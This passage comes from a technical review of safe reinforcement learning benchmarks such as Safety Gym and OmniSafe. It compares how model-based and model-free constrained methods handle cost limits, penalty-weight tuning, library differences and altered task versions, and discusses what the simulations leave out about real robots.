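| Tasks where the final cost met the limit | 2 | 4 |
| Tasks with the higher final cost | 3 | 4 |
| Average unsafe steps per 1,000 training steps | 26.0 | 42.3 |

The stricter limit therefore reduced unsafe steps in training by almost 40% over runs of equal length. But reducing the limit by 92% reduced the final cost by only 28%. The agent met the limit of 2 on only two tasks, DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1, where its returns were 0 and 0.2. The strict limit gave a higher final cost on PointGoal2, PointPush1 and PointButton1, but these differences are smaller than the spreads.

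Three mechanisms can make a Lagrangian method fail at a tight limit. One is an imbalance in how the multiplier λ changes, which may also have hurt CAP's results in OmniSafe's tests. When the limit d is small, a batch of episodes with many unsafe steps raises λ far more than a batch with none lowers it. If d = 2, it takes 24 batches with no unsafe steps to undo one that averages 50 per episode, compared with one batch if d = 25. Optimisers such as Adam rescale these changes but do not remove the imbalance. While λ stays high, the training objective gives little weight to reaching goals.

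Noise is also a factor. Suppose a policy's average cost is exactly 2 per episode because one episode in 20 has a cost of 40 and the rest have none. A batch of 20 episodes has zero total cost 36% of the time, and includes two or more episodes with a cost of 40 26% of the time. λ then falls after some batches and jumps after others, although the policy has not changed. Finally, a nearly safe policy gives the critic few examples of hazards to learn from, as in Zhao and colleagues' runs with a cost limit of zero.

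Model-based planners are sensitive to limits too, as Latyshev and colleagues found with fixed thresholds before they gave SPOWL a moving one.

### How the limit can reverse a ranking

The cost limit also determines which policies count as feasible, so changing it can change which method ranks first without any new training. OmniSafe trained 16 constrained on-policy methods on PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25. The next table applies three limits to the published scores.

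| Limit applied afterwards | Feasible method with the highest return | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | PPO with early termination | 16.03 | 19.17 |
| 25 | TRPO with a PID controller | 19.24 | 21.38 |
| 30 | CPO | 20.46 | 28.84 |

A different method does best at each limit. The comparison is artificial, because every method would have behaved differently if trained for another limit, and the returns at 25 and 30 are within noise of each other. Still, it shows that a claim to be the best constrained method means little if it is based on tests at one limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) varied the limit on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 and found that its method met the limit across the range. But it did not vary the limit for the baselines, so the results cannot show whether the ranking changes.

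### One algorithm in three libraries

Programmers who implement PPO fill in details that its standard description leaves open, such as how to normalise observations, scale rewards and set the learning rate. OmniSafe's developers compared their unconstrained PPO with the versions in two general-purpose libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, on the six velocity tasks. The table gives the returns.

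| Task | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 ± 658 | 2,607 ± 1,416 | 1,781 ± 781 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 ± 1,564 | 6,299 ± 1,692 | 5,075 ± 2,225 |
| Hopper | 2,680 ± 922 | 1,835 ± 862 | 839 ± 351 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 ± 608 | 677 ± 190 | 763 ± 170 |
| Swimmer | 113 ± 20 | 38 ± 9 | 274 ± 88 |
| Walker2d | 3,806 ± 1,548 | 3,748 ± 1,833 | 3,304 ± 706 |

The best library's return is 3.2 times the worst's on Hopper and 7.2 times on Swimmer, while the Walker2d results are indistinguishable. No library is best throughout. OmniSafe leads on four tasks with PPO, and Stable-Baselines3 leads on four with TRPO. OmniSafe's developers ran the comparison themselves and presumably knew their own code best.

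Run length matters even more on some tasks. The same page lists a return of 9,116 for OmniSafe's PPO on Humanoid after 10 million steps. That is eight times the figure above, so the library comparison probably used much shorter runs.

These differences affect the normalised scores that Ray and colleagues introduced, because the denominator is PPO's return. A constrained method that has a return of 800 on Hopper scores 0.30 against OmniSafe's PPO and 0.95 against Stable-Baselines3's.

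Agreement is better on navigation tasks, at least between SafePO and OmniSafe. The returns of PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 differ by at most 1.3 between the two libraries. Costs agree less well. PPO-Lagrangian's final cost on PointGoal1 is 37.62 in SafePO, far over the limit, and 25.80 in OmniSafe. On CarGoal1, its cost is lower in SafePO (9.84) than in OmniSafe (21.72). Ji and colleagues also found that their version of CPO matched OpenAI's in return but not in cost. The same group wrote both SafePO and OmniSafe, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent implementations would be.

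Some results that look like replications are copies of published figures. Gorbov and colleagues' return and cost scores for PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 match OmniSafe's published figures after rounding. OmniSafe trained those agents with a cost limit of 25, but Gorbov and colleagues compare them under a limit of 40. Hazra and colleagues ran their own experiments but adapted all their baselines from OmniSafe's code, so a weakness in that code would also affect their results.

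### Tuning the weight on the cost

Even with the same code, a Lagrangian method needs a starting value and an update rate for its penalty multiplier λ, and often a ceiling. Hazra and colleagues call such methods very sensitive to these settings, which differ widely between published baselines. λ starts at 1 in the TRPO-Lagrangian that Liu and colleagues ran and at 0.001 in SafePO's version. From the first update, Liu and colleagues' version penalises an unsafe step as much as it rewards a point of return, unlike SafePO's, so the two explore quite differently.

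*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the weight is hard to settle. For a fixed policy with average cost c, the method looks for the λ between 0 and some maximum that minimises

λ (d − c)

If the cost limit d is 25 and the cost c is 24, the expression λ(d − c) equals λ, which is smallest when the weight λ is 0. If c is 26, the expression equals −λ, which is smallest when λ is at its maximum. The best λ therefore jumps from 0 to its maximum as the cost crosses the limit, even when the cost estimate is exact. Real programs change λ in small steps, so it lags behind the cost, which produces the oscillation that Stooke and colleagues described.

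Adding a term (μ/2)λ², with a constant μ > 0, makes the weight λ respond continuously to the cost c. The best λ is then (c − d)/μ when c is over the limit d and 0 otherwise. The drawback is that λ is positive only while the policy is over the limit. If the task needs a weight of 5 to hold the robot back and μ = 1, the policy settles five unsafe steps over the limit. The paper also uses the variance of the cost between episodes to control how sharply λ responds.

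Other recent proposals change the rule in different ways:

- *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) borrows active disturbance rejection control from engineering. A small estimator tracks the unknown influences on the cost, and the controller compensates for them. The basic rule and the PID rule of Stooke and colleagues are special cases of it.
- Cheng and colleagues add a quadratic penalty of strength ρ, which gives the cost an effective weight of max(0, λ + ρ(Q_c − h)), where Q_c is the critic's cost estimate and h is its limit. If λ is still 0, ρ is 1 and the estimate is 3 over the limit, the weight is 3 at once, without waiting for λ to climb.
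- Hazra and colleagues drop λ and use a fixed penalty on the excess x. The penalty is x above the limit and α(e^(x/α) − 1) below it, which is a small bonus for staying under the limit that can never exceed α.

All three still require someone to choose at least one number. Cheng and colleagues found on PointButton1 that ρ worked best between 0.5 and 2. Smaller values made training unstable, and larger ones stopped the agent from exploring. The benefit of the quadratic penalty also depends on the rest of the algorithm. It helped their diffusion policy, which builds each action by removing noise from a random one in several steps, but gave no consistent improvement when added to SAC. Hazra and colleagues set α to 0.5 on velocity tasks, 0.1 on Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks and 1.0 on a third suite. With α = 0.1, the trained policies often broke the limit and earned much more reward, so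 part of their method's high return on the Goal tasks comes from this choice.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much the suitable penalty weight λ varies between tasks. Its agents adapt to a new task from a record of their earlier episodes, without any change to their networks. The experimenters tested eight fixed values of λ from 0.3 to 1,000 and looked for the largest one that kept the return above 75% of what the agent earned with no penalty. That value was 1 in DarkRoom, a simple grid world, 10 in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and Ant. The difference between PointGoal and CarGoal is less certain than the thirtyfold difference between PointGoal and DarkRoom, because 10 and 30 are neighbouring values in the sweep.

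Most of these results come from people testing their own method. OmniSafe provides a more neutral test of one older idea, the PID controller, because its developers implemented it alongside many others. PPO with the controller had a lower return than PPO-Lagrangian on all eight navigation tasks, while its final cost was higher on four and lower on four. If the controller had no effect on return, the chance of all eight differences going the same way would be about 1 in 128. With TRPO, the controller lowered the return on six tasks and the cost on five. Final scores do not show whether the controller reduced oscillation during training, which is its purpose, and better settings might change the outcome. Still, a gain in one paper's experiments evidently may not carry over to another group's code.

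### Altered copies of Safety Gym

Researchers have also changed the benchmark itself, mainly to save time. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced the off-policy method CVPO, advances the simulator further in each environment step, uses fewer steps per episode, and adds a Goal task, built from the Button task, that keeps the goals and obstacles in fixed places. The paper fixes them because random layouts increase training time and the variation between runs. According to the paper, CVPO also runs on the original tasks but may need different settings and much longer training.

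A longer time-step changes what both axes of a learning curve measure. If the time-step doubles and episodes shrink from 1,000 steps to 500, an episode covers the same simulated time, but crossing a hazard takes six or seven steps instead of 13. A cost limit of 25 then allows almost four crossings per episode instead of almost two. The robot also appears to learn in half as many environment steps, although it has driven for the same simulated time.

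Fixed layouts change the task more deeply, because a policy can memorise one safe route and a cost critic can learn that certain positions are dangerous. They should help a learned model too, by removing what makes prediction difficult in Safety Gym, so results on them are weak evidence of how well model-based or model-free methods handle a new layout. Fixed layouts also make runs more alike, so the spread measured on them will underestimate the spread on the original tasks.

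Cheng and colleagues adopted these changes in 2026 to speed up training on tasks including Button and Push. They argue that the comparisons remain valid because every algorithm faces the same tasks. This holds for the ranking on the modified tasks, but the ranking could differ on the originals. Some algorithms may gain more than others from a longer time-step or a more predictable arena, and CVPO would probably need different settings on the originals, according to its paper. Cheng and colleagues' scores and step counts also aren't comparable with results from the standard suite.

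Other versions differ in ways that matter for comparing the two families:

| Version | What it changes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| CVPO's copy | Time-step, episode length, fixed Goal layout | Steps and costs don't match the standard tasks |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Physics of Point and Car | Small differences from the 2019 results |
| The copy used for RCE | Object coordinates replace lidar, and some noisy sensor channels disappear | Prediction becomes easier |
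| OmniSafe's model-based tasks | Object coordinates, and a cost formula for the planner | Prediction becomes easier, and the planner need not learn the cost |
| Bullet Safety Gym | A different simulator, PyBullet, with its own robots and tasks | No scores in common with Safety Gym |

These changes are easy to miss because most papers that use an altered version keep names such as PointGoal1 or "Safety Gym" and describe the differences in an appendix.

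### Which findings hold across these choices

Constrained on-policy methods get much lower returns than unconstrained ones on level-2 tasks, and this is one of the most stable results. It appears in OpenAI's 2019 code, SafePO, OmniSafe and the reruns by Latyshev and colleagues, with different seeds and run lengths. On PointGoal2, unconstrained agents reach a return of about 25, while no constrained on-policy method in OmniSafe's table exceeded 4.64, apart from the two that end an episode at the cost limit. Stricter limits reduce the returns of CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian further.

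The best model-based methods' lead in return also depends little on the cost limit that a reader applies to the scores. Among the methods compared in the previous section, RCE has the highest return on PointGoal1 under any limit from 3 to 45, and on CarGoal1 under any limit from 2 to 54. In the tests by Latyshev and colleagues, SPOWL leads on all seven tasks under any limit from 6 to 34. On DoggoGoal1 it scores 19.0 ± 1.9 and every model-free method scores zero, a difference that would be significant even with two seeds if the ± is a standard deviation. Training the model-free methods for a looser limit would raise some of their returns, and the planners also benefit from better observations, so the size of the lead is much less certain than its direction.

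The ranking of constrained model-free methods varies between studies and cost limits. CPO was far less safe than the Lagrangian methods in 2019, about level with them in SafePO, and ahead or behind in OmniSafe depending on whether the cost limit is 30 or 25. Differences of a few points of return between PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and their variants are mostly within the variation across five seeds. There is little evidence that more sophisticated rules for setting the Lagrange multiplier λ help, outside the papers that proposed them.

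How SafeDreamer compares with model-free methods is also unsettled. Huang and colleagues and Latyshev and colleagues got opposite results for its return on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, and no experiment has tested the differences between their set-ups one at a time.

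## What the benchmarks do not capture

Even results that hold across seeds, cost limits and code libraries come from simulated robots that cannot break. Safety Gym is simple partly by design, because OpenAI released it to measure progress and simple costs are easy to measure. The simulator reports cost separately from reward, so a robot can't make up for unsafe steps by reaching more goals. Every unsafe step counts the same, so researchers don't have to agree on how to weigh a broken vase against a collision with a pillar. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses Safety-Gymnasium partly because it is standardised and widely used. The tasks also work as a screening test, because a method that can't keep a small robot out of a few circles on the floor is unlikely to do better around people.

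These are good reasons to use the suites, but they don't show that a method will rank the same on a real robot. The suites' omissions distort the comparison of model-based and model-free methods only if they help one family more than the other, and several probably do.

### Collisions without damage

Most comparisons of model-based and model-free methods use PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, where hazards are the only unsafe elements. An unsafe step in these tasks is therefore a step inside a hazard's circle, not a collision.

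Where collisions do count, a light touch counts as much as a hard one. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so hitting a pillar four times as fast delivers 16 times the energy. On PointPush1, which has a pillar, SPOWL's final cost was 1.8 per episode and PPO-Lagrangian's was 24.2, about 13 times as high. SPOWL also earned four times the return, so its robot probably moved faster. If all these unsafe steps were contacts with the pillar, and SPOWL's came at four times the speed, SPOWL would do slightly more damage in total. Latyshev and colleagues don't report impact speeds, so their scores don't rule this out.

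A graded cost might still favour the model-based family. If a learned model predicts the robot's speed, a planner can avoid hard impacts as soon as the designer supplies a formula for their cost, whereas a model-free critic would have to learn the new cost from real impacts.

The episode also continues after a collision, so the robot keeps earning reward and collecting data. A robot that takes 13 steps to cross a hazard collects 13 unsafe records for training its critic, while a robot that broke at the first contact would collect one. Any method that learns the cost from experience benefits from the extra records. On-policy methods probably benefit most because they can't reuse old records.

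### Free resets and repeatable mistakes

The simulator returns the robot to a safe start after every episode. A run of 10 million steps has 10,000 episodes. If a person needed one minute to reset a real arena, the resets alone would take 167 hours, compared with 17 hours for a run of one million steps. Counts of unsafe steps don't include reset time, and omitting it favours methods that need long runs, which are mostly model-free.

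Some mistakes make a reset impossible. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, give the example of a four-legged robot that falls while learning to run and is too badly damaged to try again. In their experiments, a failure ends the episode. They argue that an agent learning purely online, with only a signal that marks failures, has to fail a few times, so the aim should be to keep the number small.

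Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a model-free method that trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. An extra term in the training loss raises the critic's estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data, so untested actions look riskier. Before each step, the program draws up to 100 candidate actions from the policy and takes one whose estimated risk is below a threshold, or the least risky if it finds none. Across five simulated robot domains, Bharadhwaj and colleagues report catastrophic failure rates up to 50% lower than those of earlier safe exploration methods.

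The argument that some failures are unavoidable also applies to model-based methods that must learn the cost from data. RCE took 16 unsafe steps in its first 10,000 on PointGoal1, compared with thousands for a Lagrangian method, but 16 would still be far too many if each one destroyed a robot. The argument does not apply to a planner that is given the cost formula in advance, as OmniSafe's planners apparently were. When no failure is tolerable, having the cost formula probably matters more than having a learned model.

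### What an average hides

Safety Gym's limit applies to the average episode, so a policy can meet it even if many episodes exceed it. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) looked at how cost varies across states in a Button task with moving obstacles and a Goal task for Car. It allowed one unsafe step in ten, four times the usual limit of 25 in 1,000, and plotted the critic's estimate of future cost for states in a training batch. With TRPO-Lagrangian, the estimates clustered symmetrically around the limit, so the average met it while about half the states had estimates above it.

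That half is not surprising, since any symmetric distribution centred on the limit has half its values above it. Ma and colleagues' results for whole episodes are more informative. They ran 100 test episodes with the final networks and counted those over the limit. The returns and shares of unsafe steps below are averages over five seeds at the end of training.

| Method | Button: return | Button: unsafe steps | Button: episodes over the limit | Car Goal: return | Car Goal: unsafe steps | Car Goal: episodes over the limit |
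|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible actor-critic | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |
| CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |

On the Car Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average but broke it in 47 of 100 episodes.

Feasible actor-critic is an off-policy, model-free method that replaces the single weight λ with a network that gives a separate weight λ(s) to each state. It seeks

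max over λ, min over π, of  E_s[ −v(s) + λ(s) (v_c(s) − d) ]

where v(s) is the expected future reward from state s and v_c(s) is the expected future cost. In a comfortably safe state, λ(s) falls to zero and the policy just pursues reward. In a state that no policy can make safe, λ(s) keeps growing, and Ma and colleagues treat a value above 2 as a sign that the robot is in one. In one Button episode, the robot reached such a state among moving blocks, turned and waited, and λ(s) dropped once the blocks had moved away.

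The method's average cost is also well under the limit, so some of the reduction in bad episodes may come from the lower average rather than the separate weights. Training TRPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 6% would distinguish the two effects.

A low average cost still limits how many episodes can have a high cost. Because cost is never negative, the share of episodes with 25 or more unsafe steps can't exceed the average cost divided by 25. SPOWL averaged 1.5 on PointGoal1, so at most 6% of its episodes reached 25 unsafe steps. TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 22.98 in OmniSafe, so its share could be as high as 92%. The best model-based results therefore have a stronger guarantee for single episodes as well as a lower average. Their strict cost limits explain part of this, but PPO-Lagrangian trained with a limit of 2 still averaged 13.5 on PointGoal1, which only guarantees a share of at most 54%.

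Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require every training episode to stay within a limit of 20. Their method, MASE, trains a policy with TRPO and learns a separate predictor of the next step's cost, which also estimates its own uncertainty. An action is permissible if

predicted cost + uncertainty ≤ remaining budget

with the left side capped at 1, the most that one step can cost. If the robot has no permissible action, it makes an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns it to the start. The program then replaces the reward for the previous action with a penalty, which is larger when the predictor is more certain.

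The cap makes every action permissible while at least one unit of budget remains, so without discounting, the test restricts the robot only when the budget is nearly gone. MASE then works much like the early-termination methods in OmniSafe, except that it stops before the violation rather than after it.

On PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, with five seeds, MASE met the safety limit in every episode. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO broke it repeatedly, even after converging. Sauté RL, an earlier method for limits that must hold in every episode, broke it in some episodes. MASE had a lower final return than the other methods. Wachi and colleagues attribute this to cautious uncertainty estimates, which trigger emergency stops that cut exploration short. They acknowledge that these stops can be expensive when a person has to intervene. Safety Gym's scores do not penalize interventions, which gives an advantage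 to any method that can call for help, whether or not it has a learned model.

The strictest target is no unsafe steps at all. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive limit makes no sense when a violation is a catastrophe, and that it confuses what the designer requires with a setting that helps the algorithm learn. By their account, methods need to allow about 17 unsafe steps per episode to make progress on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on PointPush and well under one on the velocity and Circle tasks. A fixed limit of 25 is therefore much stricter on some tasks than on others. When they trained existing methods with a limit of 15 instead of zero, safety got much worse on the easy tasks with little gain in reward, and clearly worse on the hard tasks with a modest gain.

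Their own model-free method changes how each TRPO update balances safety and reward. It calculates the largest cost reduction that one small update could achieve and requires the actual update to achieve 75% of it. The rest of the update can go towards reward. Suppose the best update for safety would remove 4 unsafe steps per episode and the best update for reward would add 2. The method has to remove 3, so it mixes the two updates with weights of 5/6 and 1/6, because 5/6 × (−4) + 1/6 × 2 = −3. CPO, by contrast, ignores reward whenever it is over the cost limit and can't get back under it in one update.

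Wagner and colleagues trained for 20 million steps with five seeds and a cost limit of zero, and reported the share of episodes with no unsafe step. The last column of this table for PointGoal2 is the average cost divided by the share of episodes that had any cost.

| Method | Return | Average cost | Episodes with no unsafe step | Approximate cost of each other episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 56 |
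| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 81 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | 66 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 79 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 133 |

The first three methods would all count as feasible under a limit of 25. But SB-TRPO averages 18 unsafe steps per episode because about two-thirds of its episodes have none and the rest have around 56, more than twice the limit. No method was both useful and reliably safe, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use.

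They did not test a model-based method. In the study by Latyshev and colleagues, SPOWL reached a return of 13.7 with a cost of 4.8 on PointGoal2 after five million steps. The code and cost targets differ, but those differences can't easily explain a nearly sixfold gap in return. The share of SPOWL's episodes with no unsafe step is unknown and can't be worked out from the average cost.

### Starting from nothing

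In these benchmarks, every agent begins with random networks and no experience, but engineers who train a real robot usually have driving logs, a simulator or a safety controller. Wagner and colleagues assume that all training happens in simulation or in another setting where violations do no harm. Under that assumption, the number of unsafe steps in training, the measure on which learned models have their clearest lead, no longer matters. The remaining criteria are the quality of the final policy and the computing needed to produce it.

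Oh and colleagues show how much prior knowledge can change a safety result. They put a filter between the policy and a simulated Car:

1. The policy, which learns with ordinary SAC, proposes an action.
2. The filter simulates that action, followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy that tries to keep the car safe.
3. If the simulated car slows almost to a halt without a violation, the real action goes ahead. Otherwise the car takes the fallback policy's action.

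The filter was tested on two modified Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In Goal, the car drives to a fixed goal past four fixed pillars inside a square wall. In Circle, it drives around a circle inside a wall. Touching a pillar or crossing the wall counts as a violation. Over five seeds, the car had no violations in training, with 100,000 steps per run on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. Its final return matched or exceeded those of CPO and of unfiltered SAC, in which a violation ended the episode.

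The comparison leaves out the training needed to build the filter. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback policy for 2 million steps beforehand, 20 times the length of a Goal run. The reported count of zero violations excludes those from this phase. They took place in simulation, so they would not matter to someone with an accurate simulator. The same filter can also be reused for any number of tasks, as long as the robot and the definition of a violation stay the same.

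A safety filter provably need not reduce the return. An ideal filter blocks only the actions that could lead to a state from which safety can't be guaranteed. The filtered robot can take every safe action and no others, so the best policy it can learn is as good as the best policy that never breaks the rule. The proof assumes that such a filter exists and that every episode starts in a state from which the robot can stay safe.

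The study also tests a second filter, which uses a learned estimate of each state's safety instead of simulating ahead. This filter let some violations through, though fewer than either baseline had on either task. Both filters rely on the same kind of fallback policy, so the first filter's record of zero violations shows the benefit of accurate look-ahead. That look-ahead came from the simulator, and Oh and colleagues did not test any model-based method, so their results don't show whether a learned model could replace the simulator. Their model-free policy had fewer violations in training than any planner in the earlier comparisons, but its tasks were easier and its filter had a perfect model. Because the filter uses so much prior knowledge, calling the method model-free leaves out most of how the robot stays safe.

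### Slow robots, still obstacles and clean sensors

Safety Gym's physics may suit learned models particularly well. RCE avoided most hazards by planning eight steps ahead, which works because the robots are small and slow. Ma and colleagues use emergency braking to illustrate states that no policy can make safe. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs four seconds and 40 metres to stop. At ten decisions a second, an eight-step plan covers only 0.8 seconds, or about 16 metres, so an obstacle would enter the plan much too late for the vehicle to stop.

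A longer plan needs a more accurate model, and Wang and colleagues point out that prediction accuracy alone does not establish safety. Oh and colleagues' filter simulates up to 100 steps, while the model-based methods described earlier mostly plan or imagine 3 to 15 steps at a time. Some of those methods also use cost critics to estimate costs beyond these steps.

The Button task offers some direct evidence on moving obstacles, because it includes moving objects called gremlins. In Latyshev and colleagues' study, SPOWL kept 98% of the return of TD-MPC2, its unconstrained counterpart, on PointGoal1 but only 30% on PointButton1, the lowest share in the seven tasks. Motion may not be the only cause, since the Button task also penalises pressing the wrong button. Poor predictions may not fully explain the drop either, because Huang and colleagues' planner also had trouble on the Button task when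 it used the simulator itself to predict outcomes.

Moving obstacles would also undermine the filter study's guarantee. The filter only needs to find a way to stop, because a stopped car is safe among fixed pillars, but a moving obstacle such as a gremlin can hit a stopped car.

Physical contact has caused less trouble, at least in simple cases. On PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box, SPOWL kept 90% of the unconstrained return. The task has one box on a flat floor, so this is weak evidence about grasping or walking on rough ground.

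The sensors are cleaner than real ones. Pseudo-lidar already sorts objects by kind, so the robot never has to work out whether a shape is a wall or a goal, and planners that receive coordinates have it easier still. The filter of Oh and colleagues turns each lidar reading into a distance with the formula

distance = (1 − reading) × 3 metres

and keeps a margin of 2 centimetres. A measurement error of 5 centimetres on a real robot would be larger than the whole margin. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose internal state loses track of a hidden obstacle. Its model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in carrying out the action leaves too little time to stop. The standard lidar tasks can't produce the first step of this failure, because no object hides another, but the camera tasks can.

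No comparison of model-based and model-free methods on these suites seems to have added sensor noise or delay, or changed the friction or the robot's weight between training and testing. It isn't obvious which family such changes would affect more. If the floor gets slippery, a learned model and a policy trained on the old floor both become wrong. The model-based method may need less new data to adapt, and disagreement among its networks could help detect the change. However, a planner with an out-of-date model would act on more wrongly optimistic predictions.

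### Computing that nobody counts

Scores on these suites count environment steps but not the computation behind each step, which can exceed 100,000 network evaluations for a planner like RCE. This omission helps model-based methods, and it also affects comparisons among model-free ones. Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO with and without critics. After a small change of settings, the two versions had similar reward and safety, but the one without critics needed less than a tenth of the computation, a difference that a table of returns and costs would not show.

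Using more computation to reduce the number of environment steps is often worthwhile on a physical robot, where each step takes time and wears the hardware. In a simulator, steps run quickly, and a model-free method that needs ten times as many may still finish training first. The simulator also pauses while a planner computes, so benchmark scores don't measure whether the planner could keep up with a real robot.

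### Evidence from physical robots

No published study appears to have tested whether a method's rank on Safety Gym or Safety-Gymnasium predicts its unsafe steps on a physical robot. No hardware experiment seems to have compared the unsafe steps of model-based and model-free methods during training, either. Feasible actor-critic, MASE, SB-TRPO, the conservative critics and the safety filter were all tested in simulation.

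The closest evidence answers only part of the question. Wang and colleagues cite DayDreamer, in which researchers trained a latent world model on physical robots, so this kind of method can learn outside a simulator. They add that such advances do not by themselves establish improved safety. Oh and colleagues cite learned safety filters used in robotic walking, manipulation and high-speed car racing. These examples show that filters can scale to harder problems, but not whether model-based or model-free learners are safer when paired with them.

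To test directly whether rankings from simulation hold on a real robot, researchers could train several methods from each family in both settings and compare the rankings by unsafe steps. They would need more than a few methods, because two rankings of three methods would match exactly by chance one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five methods. The robot would also need a reliable way to detect its own unsafe steps, which the simulator does automatically.
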